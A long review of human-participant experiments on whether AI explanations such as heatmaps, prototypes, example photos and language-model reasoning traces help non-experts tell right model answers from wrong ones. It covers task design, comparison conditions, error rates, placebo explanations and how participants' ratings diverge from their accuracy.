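# Testing Whether Explanations Help Non-Experts Judge AI Outputs: Experiments with Human Participants

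## What these experiments test and what they consist of

An explanation method is a technique for showing people why an AI model gave a particular answer. Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that develops these methods. Much of its appeal comes from the idea that people who can see the reasons for an answer should be better able to decide whether to accept it. To test this idea, researchers show a model's answers to people without special training, give only some of them the explanations, and count how often each group tells right answers from wrong ones.

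In a typical trial, a participant sees a photo of a small brown bird on a web page. Beneath the photo is the species name given by an image classifier (a model that sorts pictures into categories). Beside the photo is a heatmap, which is the same photo overlaid with colour, red on the beak and throat and blue on the twigs. The red areas contributed most to the model's answer. The participant has to say whether that answer is right. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran very similar trials in *HIVE* but hid the species names.

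In *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022) asked lay participants a yes-or-no question about bird photos. Each person first saw six sample photos of the species that the model had named, so nobody needed to know birds. Half of the model's answers were wrong. Participants could err by accepting a wrong answer (overreliance) or rejecting a right one (underreliance). The table gives both kinds of error for three of the six groups, each of about 60 people.

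| What participants saw with the answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Judgements correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 59% | 10% | 65.5% |
| Similar photos from the training data | 67% | 4% | 64.8% |
| Similar photos with matching patches outlined | 47% | 14% | 69.7% |

People who saw similar photos said yes more often, whether or not the model was right. People who saw the outlined patches said no more often. The overall score hides this, and it also depends on the mix of answers. Half of the answers in the experiment were wrong, whereas the classifiers got roughly 85% of the full set of bird photos right. If people kept to the same habits at that rate, the ranking would turn over: by arithmetic from the two error rates, the similar photos would give about 87% correct judgements, the bare answer 83% and the outlined patches 81%. The explanation was also not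 the only thing that differed, because each group judged a different classifier on different photos. (All the classifiers used ResNet-50, an image network that is old by now.)

These experiments test whether people judge a model's answers better with an explanation than without one. Many studies measure something easier, such as whether people like the explanation or feel that they understand the model, but those ratings are a poor substitute. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), a critique of how the field evaluates its methods, cites early research suggesting that "placebic" explanations, which have the form of an explanation but no real content, satisfy users about as well as informative ones. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked people to judge a language model's answers to hard exam problems. Participants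 called a written argument for the answer helpful 83% of the time and the model's own reasoning text only 56.5% of the time, yet they judged 58.3% of answers correctly with the argument and 60.4% with the reasoning text.

### Forms of explanation

In these experiments, an explanation is anything shown with a model's answer to convey why the model gave it. Explanations for pictures commonly take four forms, and *Help Me Help the AI* (Kim, Watkins and colleagues, 2022) mocked up all four for users of Merlin, a phone app that identifies birds. Besides heatmaps, these were examples, which are similar pictures from the training data; concepts, which are named features such as a long beak; and prototypes, which are small patches of training photos that the model treats as typical of a species and matches to parts of the user's photo. For text, the equivalent of a heatmap is highlighted words. *Leveraging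 Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) compared highlighting with written explanations in a study of detecting fake product reviews.

Language models can also explain their answers in prose, and Palod and colleagues tested four kinds of prose explanation. One was the reasoning trace, the text that a model generates before answering. Another was a summary of the trace, which is closer to what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show their users. A second model wrote the other two after the first had answered: an argument that the answer is right, and a pair of arguments for and against it.

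None of these has to be a true account of what happened inside the model. Kim, Watkins and colleagues had no access to Merlin's models and made their explanations by hand, and Palod and colleagues cite several studies in which reasoning traces did not reflect the computation behind the answer. Researchers can still use such explanations in an experiment on judgement, because they are testing what people do with them. But a good result is not evidence that the explanation was faithful.

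A static explanation stays the same whatever the participant does, while an interactive one responds to questions or to changes in the input. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in one experiment. Both groups saw the same graphs of how temperature, hour and other features affected a model's forecast of bike rentals. One group could open a fixed list of questions and answers about how to read the graphs, and the other could ask a chatbot its own questions.

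A reasoning trace can be made interactive too. Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, split traces into self-contained steps. A reader can click on a step to see which earlier ones it depends on, or correct a faulty step and have the model redo the rest from there. Results for fixed explanations may not hold for interactive ones, or the reverse. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) includes this caution about its own findings, which come from short, fixed texts.

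### Who counts as a non-expert

"Non-expert" has two senses in this literature. A person may lack knowledge of the subject (birds, chemistry, X-rays) or knowledge of machine learning. Kim, Watkins and colleagues placed the 20 Merlin users they interviewed on both scales. One participant dealt with AI daily but knew nothing about birds, while another was an experienced birder who knew nothing about AI. The birder would learn much more than the other participant from a heatmap that highlights the wrong part of the wing, so a study that reports "lay participants" without specifying which knowledge they lacked omits a detail that could change the result.

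Researchers have several reasons for recruiting non-experts. Non-experts are the likely users, now that anyone can put a question to a language model. They are also easier to find and cheaper to pay than doctors or engineers. Finally, Palod and colleagues argue that people who can work out the answer alone do not need the explanation, and that comparing explanations among them means little. The team therefore recruited high-school graduates to judge problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges, because these graduates knew enough physics and mathematics to follow an explanation but too little to solve the problems.

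Their data fit the argument, though 25 people per group is a small sample. On problems that participants said they could not solve, those who saw only the answer judged it correctly 46.7% of the time, and those who also saw the reasoning trace did so 58.9% of the time. On problems that participants said they knew, those who saw only the answer did better, at 80.0% compared with 63.6% for those who also saw the trace.

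Kruschel and colleagues instead chose bike rentals, because everybody has some idea of how weather and season affect cycling. They deliberately trained the model on limited data so that it made errors participants could catch by common sense, such as forecasting more rentals in strong wind. That setup tests whether help with an explanation lets people apply what they already know, while the exam problems test whether an explanation can replace knowledge that people lack. Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, avoided prior knowledge by inventing a bone disease of creatures made of blocks and teaching it to every participant with the same tutorial.

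### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, divided evaluations of explanations into three levels, and researchers still use the scheme. In application-grounded evaluation, real users do their actual task. For example, doctors diagnose patients with the system's help, and the researcher checks whether they diagnose better. Human-grounded evaluation also uses human participants but simplifies the task so that lay people can do it. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and instead uses a formal measure, such as how few features a model uses, as a proxy for human understanding.

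Experiments that show bird photos to online participants belong to the second level, human-grounded evaluation. But they measure whether people catch the model's errors, which Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted to measure at the first level, in tests in real applications. The human-grounded tasks that Doshi-Velez and Kim list, such as picking the better of two explanations or predicting the model's output, do not involve judging whether the model is right.

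Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend the third level, which is inexpensive, mainly for kinds of model that someone has already tested with people. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, 2021) gives a reason for this restriction. Automatic scores for heatmaps correlated poorly with how well people and the model performed together, and on the hard task of telling dog breeds apart, people with heatmaps did worse than the model alone. At the second level, success on a simplified task may not carry over to the real one, and Doshi-Velez and Kim left open which features of the real task the simplified one has to keep.

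Few papers reach the second level. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) spent three months with a librarian refining searches of Scopus, a database of research papers. The first search found 18,254 papers with terms such as "explainable AI" in the title or abstract. The second kept the 253 that also had a word like "human" or "user" just before a word like "experiment" or "interview". Three people scored each of these by hand. They dropped 16 as off topic and found that 128 of the remaining 237 (54%) included some kind of study with people. Those 128 papers are 0.7% of the original 18,254.

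The 0.7% is best read as a lower bound. Nobody checked the 18,001 papers that the second search excluded, and its terms did not include "study", so it would have missed an abstract that mentioned only a "user study". Suh and colleagues concede that their criteria are imprecise but reply that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%. They also cite a survey by Nauta and colleagues, which found that about one in five of 300 papers from leading AI conferences included an evaluation with users. That figure may be closer to the true share at the best venues.

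However, the standard for inclusion in the 128 was low. Thirteen of those papers did not report how many people took part, and many asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable. The number that tested whether people judge answers better must be smaller. The 54% is in some ways more informative, because it means that nearly half of the papers whose abstracts used the vocabulary of human testing had not done any.

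### The parts of an experiment

A researcher first decides what judgement participants will make. Participants may give a yes or no on one answer, choose among several, or predict what the model will output, as in *CoAX* (2026). The researcher then chooses the model outputs and, most importantly, how many of them are wrong. Palod and colleagues gave each person four right answers and four wrong ones.

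Then the researcher designs the conditions. A condition is one version of the task, identical to the others except for the thing being tested, and the baseline condition is the version without an explanation. Palod and colleagues had five conditions: the answer alone, and the answer with each of their four kinds of explanation. The fake-review study had two, word highlighting and written explanations, and no baseline. A study like this can show which kind of explanation people prefer, but not whether either kind is better than no explanation.

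In a between-participant design, the researcher randomly assigns each person to one condition. People differ in ability, patience and willingness to believe a computer. If they could choose their group, or if the keenest arrived first and all went into the same one, those differences would look like an effect of the explanation. Random assignment spreads the differences evenly across groups on average, and does so more reliably when the groups are large.

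In a within-participant design, each person goes through several conditions, and researchers compare that person's results across them. Differences between people then matter much less, so the experiment needs fewer participants, but what someone learns in one condition carries over to the next. Researchers can vary the order of the conditions to offset this.

Many experiments combine the two designs. *CoAX* gave each of its 335 participants one type of explanation, to keep them from learning from one type and applying it to another, and had each person work both with and without the explanation. Johnson assigned people at random to high or low stakes and had everyone diagnose the same 40 images twice, first alone and then with the model's advice. Because the order was always the same, practice may partly explain why people were faster in the second round.

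After choosing a design, the researcher decides whom to recruit, how to screen participants and what to pay them. The researcher also decides whether participants will rate their confidence, how to score their responses, and which statistical tests to run. Fixing the scores and tests before collecting data is safest, because a researcher who has seen the results can nearly always find some measure that favours the explanation. Johnson registered the analysis of the performance measures in advance. Johnson predicted that higher stakes would reduce overreliance, but reported that overreliance increased.

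## The judgement asked of participants

Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen asked people a yes-or-no question about one bird photo at a time. With the same photos and explanations, a researcher could instead ask people to pick the right species out of four, or to point to the step where the classifier went wrong. People could also predict what the classifier will output for another photo, or give their own answer with the classifier's answer as a hint. An explanation can help with one of these tasks and be useless for another. Each task has its own chance level, the score expected from blind guessing. People can also score well on any of these tasks without using the explanation, unless the researcher prevents it.

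### Judging one answer or choosing among four

In an agreement task, the participant sees one answer with its explanation and says whether they believe the answer, or how confident they are in it. If half of the answers are right, participants who guess or who believe every answer will score 50% on average. A score well above that shows that the participant can tell right answers from wrong ones, but the explanation may not be the reason. For example, a birder who sees a photo of a wren labelled "robin" can reject the label without using a heatmap.

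In a distinction task, the participant sees several candidate answers, each with its own explanation, and picks the correct one. With four candidates, guessing is right 25% of the time. Being inclined to believe the model doesn't help, because the participant has to choose one candidate over the others. A good score therefore shows that the explanation for the right answer looks different from the explanations for the wrong ones. However, participants can just pick the candidate the model rates highest, for example the one with the reddest heatmap. This strategy succeeds whenever the model is right, whether or not its reasoning was sound.

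HIVE, from 2021, used both tasks. Kim and colleagues ran 19 studies, each testing one explanation method on one task with 50 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. To stop participants from relying on what they already knew, the researchers used photos of 200 bird species, which few lay people can tell apart, and hid the species names. Participants saw a bird and the explanations for one or more species. Without the explanations, they would have had no relevant information, so the researchers compared scores with chance instead of a baseline condition.

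The four methods all explained image classifiers of that time:

- GradCAM makes a heatmap for a classifier that someone has already trained.
- BagNet is a classifier that adds up the evidence for each class from small regions of the photo and picks the class with the highest total. Its heatmaps show that evidence directly.
- ProtoPNet compares the photo with ten prototype patches for each species.
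- ProtoTree checks for one prototype after another, and each result determines which prototype it checks next, until it reaches a species.

BagNet and GradCAM also explained classifications of photos from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into categories of objects and animals.

| Method and photos | Right answers believed | Wrong answers believed | Correct candidate picked when the model was right | Correct candidate picked when the model was wrong |
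|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% | not tested |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% | not tested |
| GradCAM, ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% | 51.2% | 30.0% |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% | 38.4% | 26.0% |

In the agreement studies, people believed more than half of the wrong answers with every explanation method. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias and attribute it to the explanations. The studies can't show that the explanations were the cause, because nobody in them judged answers without one. In the experiment by Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, people accepted most wrong answers even without an explanation, so much of the belief may come from a habit of saying yes. It is safer to conclude that people's belief depended little on whether the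 model was right. With GradCAM on birds, they believed right answers only 5 percentage points more often than wrong ones.

The two tasks rank the methods differently. On birds, BagNet did better than GradCAM in the agreement task, with a gap of 18 points between right and wrong answers. In the distinction task, GradCAM led people to the correct candidate far more often when the model was right (71.2% against 45.6%). With 50 people per study, the difference in the agreement task could be partly noise, but the difference in the distinction task is too large to be noise. The rankings likely differ because people can choose among four heatmaps by comparing them, but to judge a single one they need some idea of what a heatmap for a right answer normally looks like, and first-time participants have hardly any. The agreement task is closer to ordinary use, where people usually get one answer, but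 the distinction task is less affected by people's habit of saying yes, which is why the researchers made it their main test.

When the model was wrong, people using GradCAM on birds found the correct species 26.4% of the time, which is about what guessing would give. In the same studies, people identified the model's choice on 53.6% of these wrong answers. This suggests that the heatmaps helped people see which species the model favoured but not which one was correct, a serious limitation for anyone who hopes to catch errors with them. BagNet, by design, picks the candidate with the most strongly coloured heatmap, but its four heatmaps looked so similar that people identified its wrong choices only 30.0% of the time.

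Telling people the true category of the ImageNet photos did not help either. When the model was right, the share who picked the correct candidate fell slightly, from 51.2% to 49.2% with GradCAM and from 38.4% to 34.8% with BagNet. Kim and colleagues suggest that people who knew what the object was may have preferred heatmaps that covered it neatly.

Automatic scores for heatmaps are higher when the heatmaps are neat in this way. The researchers computed three such scores for the GradCAM heatmaps, all based on how well the coloured area matched the position of the object. In the agreement studies, the correlation between these scores and participants' confidence was close to zero. In the distinction studies, the scores had no meaningful relationship with participants' choices. Developers therefore have no reason to expect that tuning a method to raise such scores will change how people judge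 the answers.

HIVE showed participants simplified versions of two methods. The full ProtoTree had 511 decision nodes and took up to ten steps to reach a species. Pilot participants found this overwhelming, so participants in the final version made only the last two decisions, which led to one of four species. The researchers also left out most of ProtoPNet's technical details. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) object in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* that complexity is part of an explanation, and that removing it makes the comparison between methods unfair. The objection is sound, but it makes the ProtoTree result look worse, because people picked the right species only 33.8% of the time even after the simplification.

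### Locating the error

Someone who rejects a wrong answer may have spotted the mistake or may only have a vague suspicion. A researcher can find out which by asking for the first faulty step or the correct answer. Guessing is also less likely to succeed on these tasks. A random guess finds one faulty step among ten 10% of the time, and a guess at a free-text correction is almost never right. But the researcher has to know where the fault is, which is difficult when the explanation describes the internal workings of an image classifier.

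Kim and colleagues tried a version of this with ProtoTree. Participants picked the first step in the model's decisions that they disagreed with, instead of rating how alike the patches were. They scored 52.8%, which was not reliably above the chance level of 50%. (That chance level implies that the score counted whether people rejected wrong answers, not whether they chose the right step.) Participants understood decision trees, since they answered 86.5% of questions about a simple example correctly. The problem seems to be the patches. Participants' ratings of how similar a patch was to part of the photo had a correlation of 0.06 with the model's similarity scores, and people who cannot see the similarity that the model computed have no basis for saying which step went wrong.

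Asking for the correct answer works better with text. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, gave 136 people questions about short passages, along with answers from BERT, a small, older language model. Half of the answers were wrong. One question was what title Genghis Khan received after his death. BERT's answer was "Founder of the Yuan dynasty", and participants who rejected it had to type in the right title, Khagan.

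Since the passage was on the screen, a careful reader could do all this and ignore the explanation, so the useful comparison is with people who had the passage and the answer but no explanation. Two such groups scored higher than the groups who saw one common type of heatmap, words highlighted by other people, or short explanations by ChatGPT. The differences were not statistically significant, so the study does not prove that explanations did harm, but it gives no sign that they helped. The ChatGPT explanations were also at a disadvantage because Pafla and colleagues had instructed ChatGPT to explain why the given answer was correct, and for half of the questions that answer was wrong.

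### Predicting what the model will do

In *forward simulation*, the participant predicts the model's output and scores a point for matching it, even when the output is wrong. *Counterfactual simulation* is a variant in which the participant sees the model's answer to one input, then predicts its answer to an altered version. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses both terms in these senses for explanations by language models. A good score shows that the participant has a working idea of how the model behaves, but guessing between two possible outputs earns 50% on average.

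People can do well on this task without learning anything about the model. Some explanations reveal the output. LIME, for instance, lists the features that pushed a prediction up or down, and the version shown to people can include the predicted probability. People can also ignore the model and give the true answer, which matches the output whenever the model is right.

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) designed a test to rule out both. Participants studied 16 examples of a model's predictions, then predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. The new cases never came with explanations, so an explanation could not give away the model's output. The model was wrong on half of the new cases, so a participant who always gave the true answer would score 50%. The experiment used one model that classified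 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and another that predicted from a table of personal details whether someone earned over $50,000 a year. It compared five explanation methods and included a counterfactual test.

Most explanations made no clear difference. On the income data, people correctly predicted about 71% of outputs before seeing explanations, and LIME added 11 points. On the reviews, people started from about 63%, and no method added more than 4 points. In the counterfactual test, people also started from about 63%, and explanations based on a similar training example added about 10 points. The gains of 11 and about 10 points were the only significant results in 20 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one.

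In one counterfactual item where some explanations helped, the model had rated "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. The altered sentence replaced "sucks" with "bothers" and kept "funny moment". LIME had given "funny" and "moment" most of the positive weight, so a reader could infer that the rating would not change. Among those who saw LIME or the similar-example explanation, correct predictions rose from three in six to five in six.

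The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, so the results may not hold for people without that background. Colin and colleagues also object that everyone did the task first without explanations and then with them, so practice could account for some of the gains.

Their own experiment was larger and avoided this problem by assigning each person to only one condition. In each of three sessions, participants on Mechanical Turk studied five photos with the classifier's outputs and then predicted its output for seven new ones. Some saw heatmaps from one of six methods while studying, but nobody saw a heatmap during the test. To check whether any coloured overlay would make people look more carefully, a control group saw a map of the parts of the photo that catch the eye, which was unrelated to the classifier. The control group predicted about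 as well as people with no map, or slightly worse. For each of three sets of photos, about 240 people passed the screening.

Heatmaps helped most with a classifier that was supposed to tell huskies from wolves but relied on the background, such as snow or grass. By the last session, people who had studied with GradCAM heatmaps correctly predicted 84.1% of its outputs, compared with 62.9% for those who had studied without heatmaps. The gain was smaller for leaves from two plant families that lay people cannot tell apart, where the best method raised the share of correct predictions from 78.6% to 86.3%. For two kinds of fox that a standard ImageNet classifier often confused, people correctly predicted 58.8% of outputs without heatmaps, and no method reliably improved on this.

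Colin and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that a heatmap shows where the important region is but not what about it mattered. If the colour is on the snow, the rule is obvious, but if it is on a fox's ear, the viewer does not know whether the classifier responded to the ear's shape, size or fur. In support of this, they found that heatmaps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. The pattern is plausible but rests on only three sets of photos.

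People can learn to predict a model's output without being able to tell when it is wrong. Someone who has learned the snow rule will predict "wolf" for a husky in the snow and be marked correct, but to catch the model's mistake, they must also recognise a husky. In the leaf task, participants became fairly good at predicting the classifier but had no way of knowing which plant family was the right one. In practice, people can also already see the output, so they don't need to predict it. Forward simulation helps them judge answers only indirectly, when knowing the model's rule lets them see where it will fail. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) notes that few of the studies it reviews asked whether explanations help people predict the true answer instead of the model's.

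Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, used a task that lies between the two. People reviewed 40 photos of cats and dogs with labels from a simulated classifier, then predicted whether it would label each of 50 new photos correctly. During the review, the explanations highlighted faces and paws for some participants and mostly background for others. The researchers fixed the share of correct labels in advance, at 95% or 70%. Highlighting the background led people to underestimate the system's accuracy, even though they could check every label for themselves.

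### Predicting a language model

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) applied counterfactual simulation to GPT-4, a language model from 2023. The 28 volunteers saw a yes-or-no question, such as whether all birds fly, and the model's answer. They then predicted the model's answer to a changed version, such as whether some birds fly. Later they did the same while also seeing the model's written explanation of its first answer. The researchers changed each question in seven ways, such as swapping in a near-synonym or altering an assumption behind the question.

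People can score well on this task by expecting the model to repeat its first answer, provided the new question differs little from the old one. Volunteers were right 76% of the time on the near-synonyms before they saw any explanation. On altered assumptions they were right only 36% of the time, which is worse than guessing and suggests that a habit of expecting the same answer misled them.

The explanations made little difference, raising overall accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%. Accuracy fell slightly on one type of question and did not change on another. The paper's abstract claims that explanations consistently improve people's accuracy, which is a generous reading of these numbers. Volunteers always saw the explanations second, so practice could account for a gain of 2 points. Their comments show how an explanation can mislead as well as help. One explanation compared mail carriers with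 people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer took this to mean that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as a case where a persuasive detail had no bearing on the model's later answer.

The same paper also shows the risk of using models in place of human participants, which many simulation studies do because recruiting people is slow. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses a language model as the predictor, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains a new model with the same architecture as the original. Hong and Roth used language models as predictors alongside their volunteers. Explanations raised the accuracy of the weaker model by about 30 points and of the stronger one by about 15, compared with 2 points for the volunteers, who saw a smaller set of items. On the items that people had answered, the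 model's predictions matched theirs about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A test with a model as predictor can show that an explanation contains usable information, but not that people will use it.

### Deciding with the model's help

In a decision task, the participant sees a problem, the model's suggestion and perhaps an explanation, then gives their own answer. This resembles ordinary use, where people have a decision to make and rarely set out to evaluate an explanation. Some researchers ask for an answer both before and after showing the suggestion. The chance level depends on the number of options. Participants can do well by knowing the answer or by copying the model, so a researcher needs one comparison group without the model and another with the model but no explanation.

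*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether results from a prediction task carry over to a decision task. Both tasks used the same 24 photos of plates of food and the same question, whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The researchers simulated an AI that was right 75% of the time and explained its answers with either four photos of similar plates or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised. In the prediction task, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In the decision task, 102 other people answered the question themselves, and 65 of them saw the AI's suggestions with each type of explanation in turn.

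| | Predicting the AI | Deciding for oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation that more people trusted | Similar plates (58%) | Ingredient list (65%) |
| Explanation that more people preferred | Similar plates (62%) | Ingredient list (63%) |
| Correct overall | 64% with either | No significant difference |
| Correct when the AI had made a mistake | 40% with plates, 41% with ingredients | 63% with plates, 48% with ingredients |

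In the decision task, people overruled the AI's mistakes more often when they saw similar plates. This is the most important result for catching errors, and the prediction task gave no sign of it. The two tasks also disagreed about which explanation people favoured. In the prediction task it was the similar plates, but in the decision task people preferred and trusted the ingredient lists, even though the lists were less helpful for noticing mistakes.

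Buçinca and colleagues think that attention explains the difference. People who have to predict the AI must study the explanation, whereas people making a decision can skip it and accept the AI's suggestion. To test this idea, the researchers had 11 people do the decision task while talking through their reasoning, which makes it hard to skip anything. Eight preferred the similar plates, as most people in the prediction task had. This partly supports the idea, but 11 people, mainly graduate students, are too few to settle the matter. Besides asking different questions, the two tasks differed in that only the prediction task revealed the true fat content. The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results, so the reversal is probably real. Because it comes from a single problem about food, it shows that results from a simplified task can fail to carry over, but not how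 often this happens. The same concern applies to HIVE, where participants had only the explanations to look at.

The overall score in the decision task was also ambiguous. Participants were right 46% of the time without the AI, 68% with its suggestions alone, and 74% with suggestions and explanations. Copying every suggestion would have scored 75%, so explanations raised people's accuracy to about the AI's level but not above it. Only the results for cases where the AI was wrong show that one type of explanation also helped people reject its suggestions.

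### Self-rated understanding and actual performance

Several of these experiments also collected ratings from participants, which were an unreliable guide to their performance. In HIVE, participants rated their understanding of the method at 3.7 after the introduction and 3.8 after the task, where 3 meant fair and 4 meant good. After they saw their scores, the rating fell to 3.5. Several said they had done worse than expected, and nobody said they had done better. In Hong and Roth's experiment, volunteers' confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale with explanations, but their accuracy barely changed.

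Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction, and looked for a link between ratings and performance item by item. For the film reviews, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 points. That range is compatible with a weak link but not a strong one. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* nevertheless treats a positive correlation between simulation scores and human ratings as established.

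Higher ratings can even accompany worse performance. In the experiment by Pafla and colleagues, people who trusted the AI more and were more satisfied with its explanations tended to score lower. Scores were highest with the heatmaps that participants rated worst. This is partly due to the design. Half of the answers were wrong, which gave suspicious participants an advantage that might disappear with a model that is nearly always right.

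People also highly value explanations that have done little to help them. At the end of the HIVE studies, Kim and colleagues asked participants how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be for them to choose it over the one they had just used. On average, they said 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses, such as identifying birds, and 10.9 for high-risk uses, such as self-driving cars.

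## Choosing the model outputs and the comparison conditions

People can only catch a model's errors if the experiment contains some, so the researcher has to decide how many of the answers will be wrong. This decision affects every participant's score, because the share of correct judgements is a weighted average:

correct judgements = (share of answers that are right × share of right answers accepted) + (share of answers that are wrong × share of wrong answers rejected)

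A participant who accepts every answer without reading it scores 50% if half of the answers are right, and 90% if nine in ten are right. A participant who accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 60% of wrong ones scores 75% on the first set, 25 points higher than the participant who accepts everything, but 87% on the second set, 3 points lower.

An explanation that is merely persuasive can also look useful when most of the model's answers are right. Suppose people accept 80% of answers without the explanation and 95% with it, whether the answers are right or wrong. They are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but if the model is right 90% of the time, the share of answers they judge correctly rises from 74% to 86%. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, that share stays at 50%, so there is good reason to use a balanced set.

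### Rare errors

In a balanced set, the model is right half the time, but most models that people use are right much more often. People also adapt to the errors they see. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) had people classify reviews as positive or negative with a model's help and told them after each review whether they had been right. One participant stopped taking the model's advice after getting two answers wrong. Another, who had made several mistakes alone, started following the model every time. Someone who finds an error in every second answer may therefore check much more carefully than someone who finds one a week.

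In visual search studies, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. The usual example is airport security, where a screener may look at thousands of bags without seeing a weapon. Judging a model's answers is a different task, so the size of the effect may differ. But if it works in the same direction, experiments with balanced sets of correct and incorrect answers overstate the share of errors people would catch in practice.

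Testing rare errors directly takes many questions. With 40 questions and a balanced set, each participant judges 20 wrong answers. If only one answer in ten is wrong, the same participant judges four, and would need 200 questions to reach 20. Researchers can use fewer questions by keeping the balanced set and reporting separately how many right and wrong answers people accepted. Readers can then calculate the score for any error rate, provided that people would behave the same way at that rate. The work on rare targets casts doubt on that assumption.

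Every group should see the same mix of correct and incorrect outputs. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2021) drew 50 cases at random for each participant, so the model was right more often for some participants than for others. The model's accuracy on those cases was the strongest predictor of the participant's accuracy. These differences averaged out between the groups with and without explanations, but they might not in a smaller experiment.

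### What each comparison isolates

People always see an explanation with an answer, and often with a confidence score. The explanation also makes the screen look more informative. To separate these effects, a researcher can add one element at a time.

| What participants see | What a comparison with the previous row measures |
|---|---|
| The problem only | (starting point) |
| The model's answer | The effect of having the answer at all |
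| The answer and the model's confidence | The effect of knowing how sure the model is |
| The answer, the confidence and an empty or random explanation | The effect of seeing something that looks like an explanation |
| The answer, the confidence and the tested explanation | The effect of what the explanation contains |

Few experiments include all five conditions, since each needs its own participants. The first condition, which has no model, also works only if participants give their own answers, because they have no model answer to accept or reject. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) found that most studies compared an explanation with no explanation.

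Without a condition that shows the AI's suggestions alone, researchers can mistake the benefit of the suggestions for a benefit of the explanations. In the food experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, for example, suggestions and explanations together added 28 points to people's score, but 22 of those points came from the suggestions alone.

Alufaisan and colleagues had the same problem, and their experiment included the condition needed to detect it. They recruited 300 people on Mechanical Turk to predict either whether someone in US census data had a high income or whether a criminal defendant would reoffend within two years. A third of the participants worked alone, a third saw the model's prediction, and a third saw both the prediction and an explanation. The explanation was a rule listing a few facts about the person that were enough to determine the model's prediction, whatever the other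 facts were.

On the census data, people who saw the model's prediction and an explanation did significantly better than people working alone (p < 0.001). So did people who saw only the prediction (p < 0.01), and these two groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.28). Alufaisan and colleagues point out that without the prediction-only group, it would have been "reasonable but flawed" to conclude that explanations improve decisions. On the reoffending data, no group did significantly better than another. The model was right only about 69% of the time on that data, and people working alone were right 63.7% of the time, so always following the model would have gained them little.

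With 50 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a medium-sized effect, so the explanations could have had a small benefit that went undetected. The result does rule out crediting them with the whole improvement over working alone.

### Empty and random explanations

People may respond to the mere presence of a reason. In a psychology experiment by Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library's copying machine. When the researcher gave no reason, 60% agreed. When the researcher added "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing, 93% agreed, compared with 94% for a real reason.

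Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, compared real and placebic explanations in a mock-up of a nutrition app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad. Ten got no explanations, ten got real ones, and ten got placebic ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." On most of the trust questions, the typical rating was higher in both groups with explanations than in the group without. When the app recommended a salad for lunch, four people in each group with explanations chose it, and nobody in the group without explanations did.

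This result is only suggestive, because each group had ten people, all with a background in IT. The experiment also had no right answers, so it could not show whether empty explanations affect accuracy. But Eiband and colleagues are right to recommend that researchers include a placebo condition. Without one, researchers cannot tell whether people responded to the explanation's content or just to its presence.

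Researchers have since applied the idea to accuracy, though rarely. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), participants judged how large a model's error was, and every condition showed them the model's inputs and a chart of how much each had contributed. Some conditions added a written explanation, either the one for that case or a mismatched one written for a different case. Judgements were correct 45.0% of the time without an explanation, 47.9% with the matching one and 45.8% with the mismatched one. None of these differences was significant, but the results were too uncertain to rule out a moderate benefit. Participants were a little more confident with either explanation, although the increase for the mismatched one fell just short of significance.

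*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes an earlier experiment on chess puzzles in which people scored significantly higher on tests after explanations they could act on than after placebo explanations. Outperforming a placebo is harder than outperforming no explanation, and it supports the claim that the explanations' content helped.

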